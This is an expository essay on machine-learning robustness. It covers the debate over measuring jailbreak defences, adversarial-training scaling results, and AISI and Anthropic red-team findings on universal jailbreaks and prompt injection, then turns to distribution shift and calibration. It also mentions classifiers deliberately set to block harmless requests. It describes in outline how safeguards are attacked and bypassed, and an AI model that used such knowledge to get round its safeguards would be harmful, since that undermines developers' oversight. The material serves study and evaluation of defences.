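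Researchers must also decide what the attacker may do. Attacks on image classifiers were limited because making a classifier call a cat a dog is only interesting if the picture still shows a cat. A dangerous answer from a language model is unacceptable whatever the input, so researchers almost always allow any text. Some also let the attacker retrain the model, which would have been cheating in the image contest because anyone can retrain a classifier to do its job badly. An attack still shouldn't count if the user types in a dangerous text and the model repeats it, because the user has learned nothing.

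Finding the worst input is harder for language models than for image classifiers. An attacker can follow the gradient to adjust an image's colour values in tiny steps, but words can't be changed that way, and nobody has a formula for harm whose gradient could be computed. Automated attacks did better than people against image classifiers, whereas the best attacks on language models often come from human experts. Adversarial training needs a steady supply of near-worst-case examples, and without them a developer can train only on attacks that somebody has already found. Certified defences are even harder to build, because their proofs depend on a stated limit to what the attacker may do.

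Experiments are also difficult to repeat, because many important models run on their developers' servers and the developers can change them without notice. Another team can't be sure that it is testing the same system. Every safety test also needs a test of usefulness alongside it, since a chatbot can pass a safety test by refusing every request. People use chatbots for an open-ended range of tasks, so no fixed test of usefulness covers them all.

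Rando and colleagues make similar arguments about prompt injection, poisoned training data and three other problems. Prompt injection is a little easier to define, because the attacker often wants a specific action, such as sending an email, and a tester can check whether it happened. But the input is still unlimited, and a good test needs a realistic imitation of the software and accounts the model would use.

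The lack of a definition had practical consequences in June 2026. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and its developer, Anthropic, replied that this was not a real jailbreak. The model also came under an export control because of a reported jailbreak. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quoted the security expert Kate Moussouris, who had found that the behaviour amounted to fixing faulty code, which is an ordinary task for a coding model.

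After Fable 5 became available again, Anthropic published a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks and acknowledged that no agreed scale existed. The draft scale rates jailbreaks by how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks they work on, how much effort they take to use and how easy they are to find. In one worked example, a jailbroken model finds the software flaw Log4Shell. This would have been serious in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could find the flaw, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects it. The model's behaviour is the same in both cases, so a judge that sees only the text cannot measure the harm.

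### From "hard to measure" to "no progress"

Rando and colleagues discuss four opposing views, including the view that the problems look harder only because researchers have moved from toy versions to real security. They accept much of this, agreeing that the limits on pixel changes were always artificial and that researchers could have set similar limits for text. But they answer that a field that can't make progress on narrow, formal problems has little hope of solving vague ones.

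Others think jailbreaks should be *easier* to stop than adversarial pictures, because a classifier has to recognise guacamole and never mistake a cat for it, whereas a chatbot only has to never explain how to make explosives. Rando and colleagues reply that the same knowledge can be expressed in so many ways that it is difficult even to define what never explaining it would mean. Some researchers hope to recognise bad behaviour from a model's internal activity, but new attacks defeated similar detectors for adversarial pictures that had looked good at first.

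A more practical argument is that perfect robustness is unnecessary if several imperfect safeguards together make failures rare enough. Rando and colleagues agree that combining safeguards protects users, but they worry that outsiders can't properly test a complicated and partly secret system. They point to cases in other areas of security where keeping researchers out led to serious breaches.

Rando and colleagues concede that newer models may well be harder to attack than older ones in general, which some people see as evidence of progress. However, they doubt that current tests are good enough to track this. They think developers may have made typical attacks less successful but have barely improved defence against the best attacks.

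This last answer is much more moderate than the paper's title. If progress is hard to measure, nobody knows how much there has been, but concluding that there has been none requires more evidence. The history of image defences provides some, since independent retests usually found lower robust accuracy than the inventors had reported, and sometimes much lower. It makes sense to be sceptical of gains that no independent team has tested. But scepticism can go too far, since robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 did rise from 44% to 74% over the same years.

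Rando and colleagues also point out that most models still produce harmful answers under attack. But this is a yes-or-no measure, and an attacker with no limits will eventually succeed against any imperfect defence. Testing laboratories rate safes by how many minutes they resist a skilled burglar with good tools, because any safe will open eventually. If a developer raised the work needed for a jailbreak from ten minutes to ten years, the yes-or-no measure would not change. I therefore read the paper as a strong case against trusting most reported gains, but a weak case that the gains are zero.

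### What size and computing power buy

For scientific purposes, Rando and colleagues recommend narrow problems with formal definitions. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues had already studied one in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024; final version at ICML 2025). Most of them worked at FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in Berkeley. They turned language models into classifiers, so that each text again had one correct label, and allowed the attacker only to add a short string to the text.

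Howe and colleagues tested Pythia classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with about 500 million to 14 billion. Four of the six classification tasks were spotting spam, telling good film reviews from bad ones, checking whether two passwords matched and comparing the lengths of two words. The other two used people's judgements of how helpful or harmless a chatbot's replies were. On these six tasks, they took the examples that a model got right before an attack and measured what share it got wrong afterwards. In a seventh task, the Qwen models wrote free text in reply to harmful questions, and another language model judged whether they had answered.

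Size alone gave no reliable protection. On film reviews, one strong attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, however, the attack succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On word lengths, size seemed to make no difference. According to *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, FAR.AI's July 2024 account of the first results, random choices made during training could matter more than doubling a model's size, and sometimes more than multiplying it by ten. Larger Qwen models were consistently better at refusing harmful questions under attack. Howe and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which those models had already received and the classifiers had not.

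Adversarial training worked much better. Each round added 200 newly attacked examples to a pool and trained the model on a mixture of pooled examples and ordinary text. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds cut it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary text usually held steady or improved, whereas robust image classifiers lose several percentage points. Larger models needed fewer rounds than small ones to reach the same robustness, but they used more computing in total.

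The protection carried over to a weaker attack that the models had not trained against. When the attacker put the string in a slightly different place, the larger models kept most of their protection and the smaller ones kept less. No model reliably kept its protection when the string was in a very different place.

Howe and colleagues then asked who gains when both sides get more computing power. They plotted *A*, the computing an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time, against *D*, the computing the defender uses for adversarial training. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the trends were close to straight lines, which means that *A* grows roughly in proportion to *D*^s, where *s* is the slope of the line. Every slope was below 1, so for a model of any given size, the attacker gains when both sides double their computing. If *s* were 0.5, for example, doubling *D* would multiply *A*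 by 2^0.5, or about 1.4, and an attacker who also doubled their computing would succeed more than 2% of the time.

The lines for larger models were higher, though, so the same amount of defence compute forced the attacker to use more compute. If this trend continued, a defender who kept moving to larger models could eventually make attacks take more compute than defence. That is very uncertain, because the largest model had fewer than 12 billion parameters, adversarial training was the only defence, and the slopes were worse for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training.

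### Layers of safeguards

An attacker targeting a leading chatbot has to get past both the model's training and the developer's other safeguards. Developers run classifiers, which are separate AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous ones. They also restrict who can use certain abilities and look for misuse afterwards.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests such systems by posing as an attacker. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* has the best-known evidence of progress. The testers looked for *universal* jailbreaks, which work across a range of malicious requests, in two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes and a publicly known weakness to get help with biological misuse from the earlier system, but over seven hours and a new jailbreak to get it from the later one.

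The UK government described this as a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations. The arithmetic is right, but the figure comes from two systems and one subject, biology, which is among the most heavily defended. Jailbreaks were often much easier to find in other subjects. AISI also found that recent systems from different developers varied greatly, with some still vulnerable to basic, widely available jailbreaks. Part of the 40-fold difference may therefore reflect which systems the testers compared.

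Using data from a public attack competition, AISI found that capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' robustness (R² = 0.097), so more capable models were not necessarily safer. This agrees with Howe and colleagues' finding about model size. AISI concluded that the strength of a system's safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into them.

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) gives newer figures for Claude Fable 5.1. Three outside companies tried to get the model's help with cyberattacks. In the table, an exploit is a program that takes advantage of a software flaw, and a dual-use question is one whose answer could help either attackers or defenders.

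| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours and over 6,500 requests | No universal jailbreak; no complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone |
| 10a Labs | Over 6,700 automated and manual prompts | No output that an attacker could turn into a weapon |
| Gray Swan | Automated attacker; 24 pieces of code with known flaws | Fable 5.1 found flaws, which Anthropic allows, but produced no working exploit |
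| Gray Swan | Automated attacker; 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions | Useful information on two dual-use questions and no harmful ones |

These results are not directly comparable with the ten minutes or seven hours, although they look much better. The subject was different, and the 74 hours is when the testers stopped, not when they succeeded. Anthropic also decided what counted as a break. Trajectory Labs reported 11 candidates, and Anthropic concluded that in all of them Fable 5.1 had answered requests that its policy allows. In four of those sessions the testers ended up with a working exploit, after a second, less capable model had supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that less capable models could produce comparable results unaided, which would mean that Fable 5.1 added little, but this is a prediction rather than a test result.

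The extra layers are important because the model does not refuse every malicious request on its own. Anthropic gave the same model, without the additional safeguards, 61 malicious requests for a coding agent and ran each one ten times. It refused 90.3% of the time, so roughly one attempt in ten got past its refusals without any jailbreak. This was no better than the earlier Mythos 5, which refused 90.7% of the time.

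Layered defences can also block harmless requests. Anthropic deliberately sets Fable's classifiers to block some of these so that fewer harmful requests get through. It expects Fable 5.1 to block fewer harmless requests than Fable 5 did at launch, but more than Claude Opus 5, another of its models.

### Average cases and worst cases

Gray Swan's result on harmful questions is an average-case measure. Its attacker got nothing useful from 100 attempts, which is encouraging, but the defence could still fail fairly often. If the true success rate were 3%, an attacker would still get nothing useful from 100 questions about one time in twenty.

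Even a very low success rate per attempt may not stop a determined attacker. If a developer cuts that rate from 10% to 0.1%, casual misuse falls a hundredfold. But someone who makes 5,000 independent attempts still has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once, unless the developer closes the account first.

Prompt injection has the same problem on a larger scale, because an attacker can send one email to thousands of people whose AI agents will read it. If the instruction works on one agent in 200, an email that reaches 1,000 agents will compromise about five. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 is its most robust model so far on an external prompt injection benchmark. The tests cover the whole product, in which a classifier can pass a suspicious request to an older model, so the results don't show how much the new model itself has improved. In another 2026 system card, Anthropic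 reported that Claude Sonnet 5 also resisted prompt injection better than its predecessor. These are useful average-case gains, but they don't establish what the best attacker could do.

The worst-case evidence is less encouraging, because by December 2025 AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. The jailbroken systems answered almost as accurately as a similarly capable model with no safeguards. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The number of expert hours needed to break a system is therefore a weaker measure of its defences, since a computer can now do some of the work.

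For Fable 5.1, Anthropic has found no evidence of a jailbreak at the top of its severity scale, meaning one that is easy to find, easy to use and effective across many dangerous tasks. It does not expect its classifiers to be perfectly robust. The worst case has therefore hardly changed if the measure is whether any attack can succeed, but it has improved for some systems and some subjects if the measure is how much effort an attack takes. Nobody has published a consistent series of measurements like the one for CIFAR-10.

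AISI argues that making attacks harder is worthwhile even if determined attackers eventually succeed, because it gives others time to prepare. That time is limited because the cost of building a model with a given capability has historically fallen quickly, and once developers release such a model's weights, users can cheaply remove its trained refusals and switch off any separate monitoring.

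## Accuracy tests on data unlike the training data

Models also fail when nobody is attacking them. A speech recogniser that struggles in a café has simply met sounds that were rare in its training data. Since 2016 researchers have built large public tests of how much accuracy a model loses in this way, mostly using photographs. (Whether its confidence drops along with its accuracy is a separate question, about calibration.)

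### A second test set for ImageNet

By 2019 ImageNet had been the main test for image classifiers for almost ten years. It has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, and developers had tuned one model after another against the same test pictures. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested those models on ImageNetV2, a new test set made in the same way. They collected photographs from a similar period on Flickr, which the ImageNet team had also used. They hired workers on the same crowdsourcing site to check the labels using the original instructions, then drew 10,000 pictures from those that passed.

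Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model went from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a well-known older network, went from 56.5% to 44.0%.

Recht and colleagues concluded that the models scored lower on the new pictures because those pictures were slightly harder, not because years of tuning had overfitted the models to the old ones. If overfitting were the cause, the newest models, which had the most tuning behind them, should have gained little on the new pictures. Instead, each extra point on the old test set went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. On a test set built from only the easiest candidate pictures, the models got almost exactly their original scores.

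The pictures don't seem to be harder for people. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which people scored about the same on both sets. So a careful attempt to reproduce the same distribution still produced a shift that lowered every model's accuracy by more than ten points but barely affected people's.

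### Fog, blur and new hospitals

Tom Dietterich, an organiser of the first workshop, helped to build a test with much more obvious changes. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet test pictures to which software had added 15 kinds of damage, including fog, snow, motion blur and electronic noise, each at five strengths. Developers were not supposed to train on these kinds of damage, because the test was meant to measure how well a model handles damage that was not in its training data.

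For each kind of damage, Hendrycks and Dietterich added up a model's error rates at the five strengths and divided by the same total for AlexNet. The average of the 15 ratios is the *mean corruption error*, on which AlexNet scores 100 by definition. ResNet-50, a later network, scored 76.7, so it made about 23% fewer errors on damaged pictures. On undamaged pictures its error rate was 45% lower (23.9% against 43.5%). They also measured how many *extra* errors the damage caused, and by that measure there had been almost no progress from AlexNet to ResNet, which means accuracy on damaged pictures had improved mainly because accuracy on all pictures had improved.

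Artificial fog may not resemble the changes a system meets in use. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues therefore collected ten datasets with real shifts for *WILDS* (2020), with help from experts in each subject. Percy Liang, who had helped organise the first two workshops, was on the team. In some of the datasets, the test data comes from places missing from the training data, such as a new hospital. In others, the training data covers every group, but the model is scored on the group where it does worst.

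The table shows six of the ten. "Ordinary training" minimises the average error on the training data, and the last column gives the best result from three methods designed for distribution shift.

| Task | What changes | Familiar data | Shifted data, ordinary training | Shifted data, best special method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue slides | New hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% | 68.4% |
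| Naming animals in photographs from automatic cameras | New cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 |
| Classifying land use from satellite images | Later years, worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% | 31.7% |
| Spotting toxic online comments | Worst demographic group | 92.2% | 56.0% | 70.0% |
| Judging the sentiment of product reviews | New users, 10th percentile | 71.9% | 53.8% | 53.3% |
| Completing computer code | New software projects | 75.4% | 67.9% | 65.9% |

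(The animal scores are not plain accuracy but a measure that gives rare species the same weight as common ones.)

Some of these gaps are hard to interpret. A model that finds wheat heads in photographs may do worse in North American fields than in European ones because it was trained on European fields, or because the North American wheat is harder to pick out. To separate the two explanations, Koh and colleagues trained a second model on a mixture that included data from the new locations, then tested both models on the same pictures. For wheat, the second model scored 63.3% and the first 49.6%, so the missing training data accounted for nearly 14 points. They could not make this comparison for every dataset. The tumour figures, for example, compare slides from different hospitals, and some hospitals' slides may be harder to classify than others.

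WILDS also can't show how often real shifts cause large drops in accuracy, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets where they did. They examined several others, including one on recognising objects seen from cars in different places, and left them out because accuracy barely fell.

### Methods designed for shift

By 2020 researchers had proposed dozens of training methods for this problem. Most need training data from several sources, such as different hospitals, and are designed to find patterns that hold in all of them, in the hope that these patterns will also hold at a new hospital. One method, CORAL, trains the network to represent data from every source with similar averages and correlations.

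Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) that many reported gains came from unequal comparisons. Every method has settings to choose, and the results depend heavily on how a researcher chooses them. Someone who picks the settings that work best on the fifth hospital has used data that the method was supposed to do without. Many researchers did not report how they chose their settings.

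Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used their test, DomainBed, to compare eight special methods with ordinary training, giving each the same networks, data and number of attempts to find good settings. The test covered seven collections of images, including one with photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. They held out each source of images in turn and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks. Ordinary training averaged 67.0% on the held-out sources. The best special method, CORAL, averaged 67.2%, and the worst averaged 65.5%. They also tried two other rules for choosing the settings. Under all three rules, no method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average.

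WILDS reported much the same result on real shifts, except for the toxic comments. On those, a method that gives more weight during training to the worst-performing group raised that group's accuracy from 56% to 70%. This makes sense because the training data already included the group. Making accurate predictions for a hospital that is missing from the training data is much harder.

These results are strong evidence that several years of inventing such methods had produced little, though they don't prove that no such method can work. They came from people with no new method to promote. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also doubted whether the task was sensible. Nobody had explained why a network trained only on photographs should recognise cartoons, and anyone who needed to classify cartoons would collect and label a few.

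### Effective robustness and CLIP

Suppose that one model falls from 80% to 75% when the data changes, and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second is still slightly better on the new data, but it has lost 14 points and the first has lost only 5. Taori and colleagues wanted to measure this steadiness separately from general accuracy. They plotted the two accuracies of 78 standard ImageNet models against each other and found that the points lay close to a line, which gives the accuracy on shifted data that one would expect from a model's ordinary score. *Effective robustness* is the amount by which a model beats that expectation:

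*ρ* = acc₂ − *β*(acc₁)

Here acc₁ is a model's accuracy on the ordinary test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted data, and *β* is the line.

Taori and colleagues then tested 204 models under 213 conditions. A model's resistance to artificial damage was a poor guide to its resistance to natural changes, and most techniques meant to improve robustness gave no effective robustness to natural changes. Adversarial training was a partial exception. It helped models give steady answers on neighbouring frames of a video, with an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one test. But those models were so much less accurate overall that their accuracy on the shifted frames was still 8.5 points lower than that of comparable ordinary models. More varied training data was the only thing that helped on several natural shifts, and it usually added only a point or two.

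A much bigger gain came in 2021 with CLIP, a model described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford et al., 2021). CLIP was trained to match 400 million images from the web with the text that accompanied them. To use it as a classifier, someone writes a short description of each category, such as "a photo of a banana", and CLIP picks the one that best fits the picture. It can therefore be tested on ImageNet without training on ImageNet's labelled examples, which researchers call *zero-shot* classification.

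The best CLIP model got 76.2% on the ordinary ImageNet test. On ImageNetV2, the line that Recht and colleagues fitted predicts 1.11 × 76.2 − 20.2, or 64.4%. CLIP actually got 70.1%, so its effective robustness was 70.1 − 64.4 = 5.7 points. It lost about 6 points between the two tests, where a standard model with the same ordinary score would have lost about 12. (Taori and colleagues used a slightly curved version of the line, because a straight one predicts only 91% on ImageNetV2 for a model that is perfect on the original. Their version gives somewhat different numbers, especially for very accurate models.)

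CLIP did even better on pictures that look less like ImageNet. The next table compares it with Noisy Student, one of the best earlier models, and with a version of CLIP that Radford and colleagues adapted by fitting a simple classifier to ImageNet's labelled training pictures.

| Test | CLIP, zero-shot | CLIP, fitted to ImageNet | Noisy Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 85.4% | 88.3% |
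| ImageNetV2 | 70.1% | 75.9% | 80.2% |
| Art and other renditions | 88.9% | 84.2% | 74.7% |
| Black-and-white sketches | 60.2% | 57.4% | 47.6% |
| Photographs that fooled an older network | 77.2% | 75.3% | 84.9% |

Zero-shot CLIP was 12 percentage points less accurate than Noisy Student on ImageNet but over 12 points more accurate on sketches. Radford and colleagues found that CLIP models reduced the gap between accuracy on ordinary and shifted data by up to 75% across the natural shifts they tested. This was a striking improvement after years in which special training methods had achieved almost nothing.

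### Whether CLIP generalises or has seen it before

CLIP was trained on 400 million images from the web, including many sketches and paintings. Radford and colleagues acknowledged that test sets of such images may therefore have resembled its training data. They searched the training data for copies of test images and found few. The median overlap across 35 datasets was 2.2%, and it had almost no effect on the scores. But a model can benefit from having seen thousands of other sketches even if it never saw the ones in the test.

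CLIP read only 88% of handwritten digits correctly, worse than a very simple classifier that works directly on the pixels. Its training data contained almost no similar images. Radford and colleagues concluded that CLIP does little to fix the underlying brittleness of neural networks, and instead relies on training data so broad that nearly any image will resemble some of it.

CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways, so Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested the possible causes of its robustness separately. To test whether learning from language helped, they found the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet pictures. They trained one model on the pictures with this text, as CLIP does, and another on the same pictures with ordinary category labels. Training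 with the text gave no extra robustness. They also ruled out the size of the dataset, because earlier studies had found that training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged. That left the variety of the images as the main cause. Text mattered only indirectly, because it lets developers use web images that nobody has sorted into categories.

This still leaves open whether varied training data helps a model generalize or just includes examples like those in the test. Mayilvahanan and colleagues have run two experiments to test this, and the results initially seem to conflict.

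*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) removed the training images that resembled the test images more closely than ImageNet's own training images do. A CLIP model trained on the rest lost little accuracy and was still far more robust than ImageNet models with similar accuracy on the standard ImageNet test. Close matches in the training data therefore can't explain most of CLIP's success.

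*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) sorted web images into about 57 million natural photographs and 16 million renditions, such as drawings and paintings, and trained CLIP on the photographs alone. At every dataset size tested, this model did much worse on renditions than one trained on an equally large mixture of both. Replacing some of the photographs with renditions greatly improved performance on renditions.

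The two results are consistent if CLIP needs to be trained on a style but not on the particular picture. Removing the sketches most like those in a test leaves many others to learn from, whereas training only on photographs leaves none. On this reading, CLIP generalises well within the kinds of image it was trained on and much less well to a new kind. The second experiment is closer to the April 2016 workshop call's question about zero overlap between training and test data.

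*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) compared CLIP with standard ImageNet models on a wider set of tests and found that CLIP was generally no more robust than those models, except on natural shifts.

### Easy questions for the models of 2026

ImageNetV2 was informative because everybody knew what the models had trained on. Outsiders rarely know this about a leading model in 2026, so they often can't tell whether a test differs from its training data. One response is to test instead whether the model gets simple tasks right every time.

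*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), published in November, is such a test. It has 544 questions that most people should find easy, in groups of four closely related versions. In one question, the test-taker sees a picture of coffee mugs and must count those at the front with no steam rising from them. In another, the test-taker must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

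The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. But when a model had to be right on repeated tries and related versions of a question, the same five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Part of this drop is expected, since a model that is right 97% of the time will get four independent answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The drop still matters, because software that calls a model thousands of times a day will run into the failures. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped much less with visual perception than with text.

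These figures don't measure how often the models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had got it wrong in four tries. They also wanted failures that people would find absurd. The test shows that the best models still have such weak spots, but it can't show whether unfamiliar data causes them, which was the older question about shift.

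### What became of adaptation

The workshop organisers used "adaptation" for a harder case, in which the data changes a lot and the model has to change with it. Much of this adaptation now relies on three techniques.

*Fine-tuning* continues a model's training on labelled examples of the new data, and can be very effective. When Radford and colleagues fitted a simple classifier on top of CLIP using labelled handwritten digits, its accuracy on digits rose from 88% to 99%. But the gain may not extend beyond the new data. Fitting CLIP to ImageNet raised its ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points, which they equated to about three years of progress in the field, but slightly lowered its average accuracy on the shifted tests. Accuracy rose on ImageNetV2 because it closely copies ImageNet, but fell on art and sketches. Using fewer ImageNet examples preserved more of the robustness, but even a version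 fitted to 16 examples per category, which matched zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet, was less robust than zero-shot CLIP. Fang and colleagues cite a study that found effective robustness fell almost steadily during fine-tuning.

*Test-time adaptation* uses the unlabelled inputs that arrive while a system is running. If a camera's pictures become darker, for instance, the system can re-estimate what a typical picture looks like and adjust. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz thought this direction promising but did not test it. It suits the 2016 question best, because it needs no labels from the new data. But it still relies on something like the covariate shift assumption. If a company redefines which messages count as urgent, the unlabelled messages contain no sign of it. (What a model's makers can guarantee without labels is a mathematical question.)

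The third technique is to put a few worked examples in a language model's prompt, without changing the model's weights. Five messages with the company's new urgency labels may be enough to convey the new rule. Some kinds of adaptation now take very little work, but someone still has to notice that the rule has changed and supply the correct labels.

For a human comparison, Radford and colleagues asked five people to name the breeds of cats and dogs in photographs, allowing them to answer "I don't know". Their average accuracy was 54% without examples. Seeing one sample picture of each breed raised it to 76%, and a second picture did not raise it further. Almost all of the improvement came on pictures they had been unsure about, so they had known where they needed help.

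The adaptation question has therefore mostly been *reframed*. Developers have succeeded mostly by broadening the training data, which makes large shifts rarer, and by supplying labelled examples after a person has spotted the problem. Both help in practice, and accuracy on many kinds of shifted data has clearly *progressed*. But a system given a truly new kind of input, without labels or human monitoring, still has much the same problem that CLIP had with handwritten digits.

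## Measurements of calibration under shift

In the workshop calls from September 2016 onwards, the topic of awareness included how a system could tell that it had become poorly calibrated. Most research since then has addressed the easier question of how large the calibration error is.

### The formula and a flaw in it

As a formula, the expected calibration error (ECE) over groups of predictions with similar confidence is:

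ECE = Σ (|*B*ₘ| / *n*) × |acc(*B*ₘ) − conf(*B*ₘ)|

Here *n* is the total number of predictions, |*B*ₘ| is the number in group *m*, acc is the fraction of the group's predictions that are correct, and conf is its average confidence. Suppose a model makes 100 predictions at 90% confidence and gets 70 right, and another 100 at 60% confidence and gets 60 right. The gap between accuracy and confidence is 0.20 in the first group and 0 in the second. Each group holds half the predictions, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

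A model can get a perfect ECE of zero even if its confidence figures don't show which predictions are more likely to be wrong. The model above is right 130 times out of 200, or 65% of the time. If it attached 65% to every prediction, all 200 would fall into one group whose confidence matched its accuracy. But because the figures would all be the same, they wouldn't help anyone decide which predictions to hand to a person.

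For this reason, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) also reported the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower scores are better. Suppose a model gets every question right in the easy half of a test and 30% right in the hard half. If it reports 100% confidence on the easy half and 30% on the hard half, its ECE is zero and its Brier score is 0.105. If it reports 65% on every question, its ECE is still zero, but its Brier score is 0.23.

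### Overconfident networks and temperature scaling

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reported the best-known early measurements. It found that newer networks were more accurate than older ones but much more overconfident. On CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, an older five-layer network had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.9%, and a 110-layer network had one of 16.5%. On most of the paper's datasets, ECE was between 4% and 10%.

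Guo and colleagues explain the miscalibration by arguing that training keeps rewarding confidence after it has stopped being useful. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can reduce its loss further only by becoming more certain about them, and a larger network can do this to a greater extent. In one training run, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the quality of the network's probabilities got worse. The paper reports that larger networks tend to be less well calibrated, but it does not claim that size is the cause.

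"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" also presented a simple correction, *temperature scaling*. An engineer trains the network as usual, freezes it, and runs it on labelled examples held back from training (5,000 pictures for CIFAR-100). The engineer then divides all the raw scores by a single number *T*, the temperature, before converting them into probabilities. Finding the *T* that minimises the loss on these examples takes a computer a fraction of a second, and the engineer uses that *T* for every later input.

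In the earlier example, raw scores of 5 and 2 gave a confidence of 95%. Dividing them by *T* = 2 gives 2.5 and 1, so the odds are *e*^1.5 to 1, or about 4.5 to 1, and the confidence falls to 82%. The same answer still has the highest score, so accuracy doesn't change.

Temperature scaling, which adjusts a single parameter, cut the 110-layer network's calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%. A correction with about 10,000 parameters overfitted the held-out images and raised the error to 25.5%. So the networks seem to have been overconfident in a fairly uniform way.

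However, Guo and colleagues assumed that the held-back examples and the later inputs came from the same distribution. If fog arrives after the engineer has chosen *T*, nothing in the method changes *T* or raises an alarm.

### How the correction decays

Ovadia and colleagues, at Google and DeepMind, tested what happens when that assumption fails. They used several kinds of data:

- Handwritten digits, which they rotated or slid sideways by increasing amounts.
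- CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures with 16 of Hendrycks and Dietterich's kinds of artificial damage, each at five strengths.
- Messages from online newsgroups, with ten topics for training and ten others for testing.
- An advertising dataset of 37 million records, in which they replaced a growing share of the category entries with random ones.

They compared a plain network and temperature scaling with several methods that average over many versions of a network. *Dropout* switches off random parts of the network and averages the results of many runs. An *ensemble* averages separate networks (ten in the main tests), each trained from a different random start. *Variational inference* learns a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single value. They also tried versions of dropout and variational inference that need less computation because they affect only the network's last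 layer.

The table shows the median and upper quartile of ECE across all types and severities of image corruption.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Dropout | 3.4% | 17.4% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Ensemble | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

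Calibration got worse for every method as the damage to the pictures increased. Temperature scaling worked well on undamaged and slightly damaged pictures, but its error rose sharply after that. On the advertising data it did worse than the plain network, with a median error of 11.3% against 9.7%. Ovadia and colleagues concluded that good calibration on ordinary test data does not usually carry over to shifted data.

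Ensembles did best overall, probably because separately trained networks tend to make similar predictions on familiar inputs and different predictions on unfamiliar ones. Suppose six of ten networks label a foggy picture "frog" and four label it "cat", each with 95% confidence and the other 5% on the other animal. The average confidence in "frog" is then 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 5% = 59%. A single network with twice as many filters was no better calibrated than the original, so the benefit did not come from size alone. Five networks gave most of the gain but still took five times as much computation to run as one.

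The victory was not complete. On the advertising data, ensembles had the best Brier scores at most levels of shift, but their median ECE was 10.0%, slightly worse than the plain network's. Variational inference did best on shifted digits but was hard to get working on larger problems, which is a warning against drawing conclusions from digits. And when the inputs belonged to none of the training categories, most methods were confidently wrong. In one test, networks trained on ten classes of bacteria received DNA from those and sixty others. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the predictions made with at least 90% confidence were right. (Detectors built to flag unfamiliar inputs are another line of work.)

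### Newer image models

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) measured 180 image classifiers and reached a more optimistic conclusion. The best recent models were both highly accurate and well calibrated, and their calibration worsened more slowly than that of older models as images were corrupted. The models with the best combinations of accuracy and calibration on ordinary images also had the best combinations on drawings and under other natural shifts.

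The findings differ mainly because the two teams compared different things. Ovadia and colleagues tried several methods on the same kinds of network, which for images were mostly *convolutional* networks, which slide small filters across the image. Minderer and colleagues compared whole families of networks, and the two that did best, Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers, are not convolutional.

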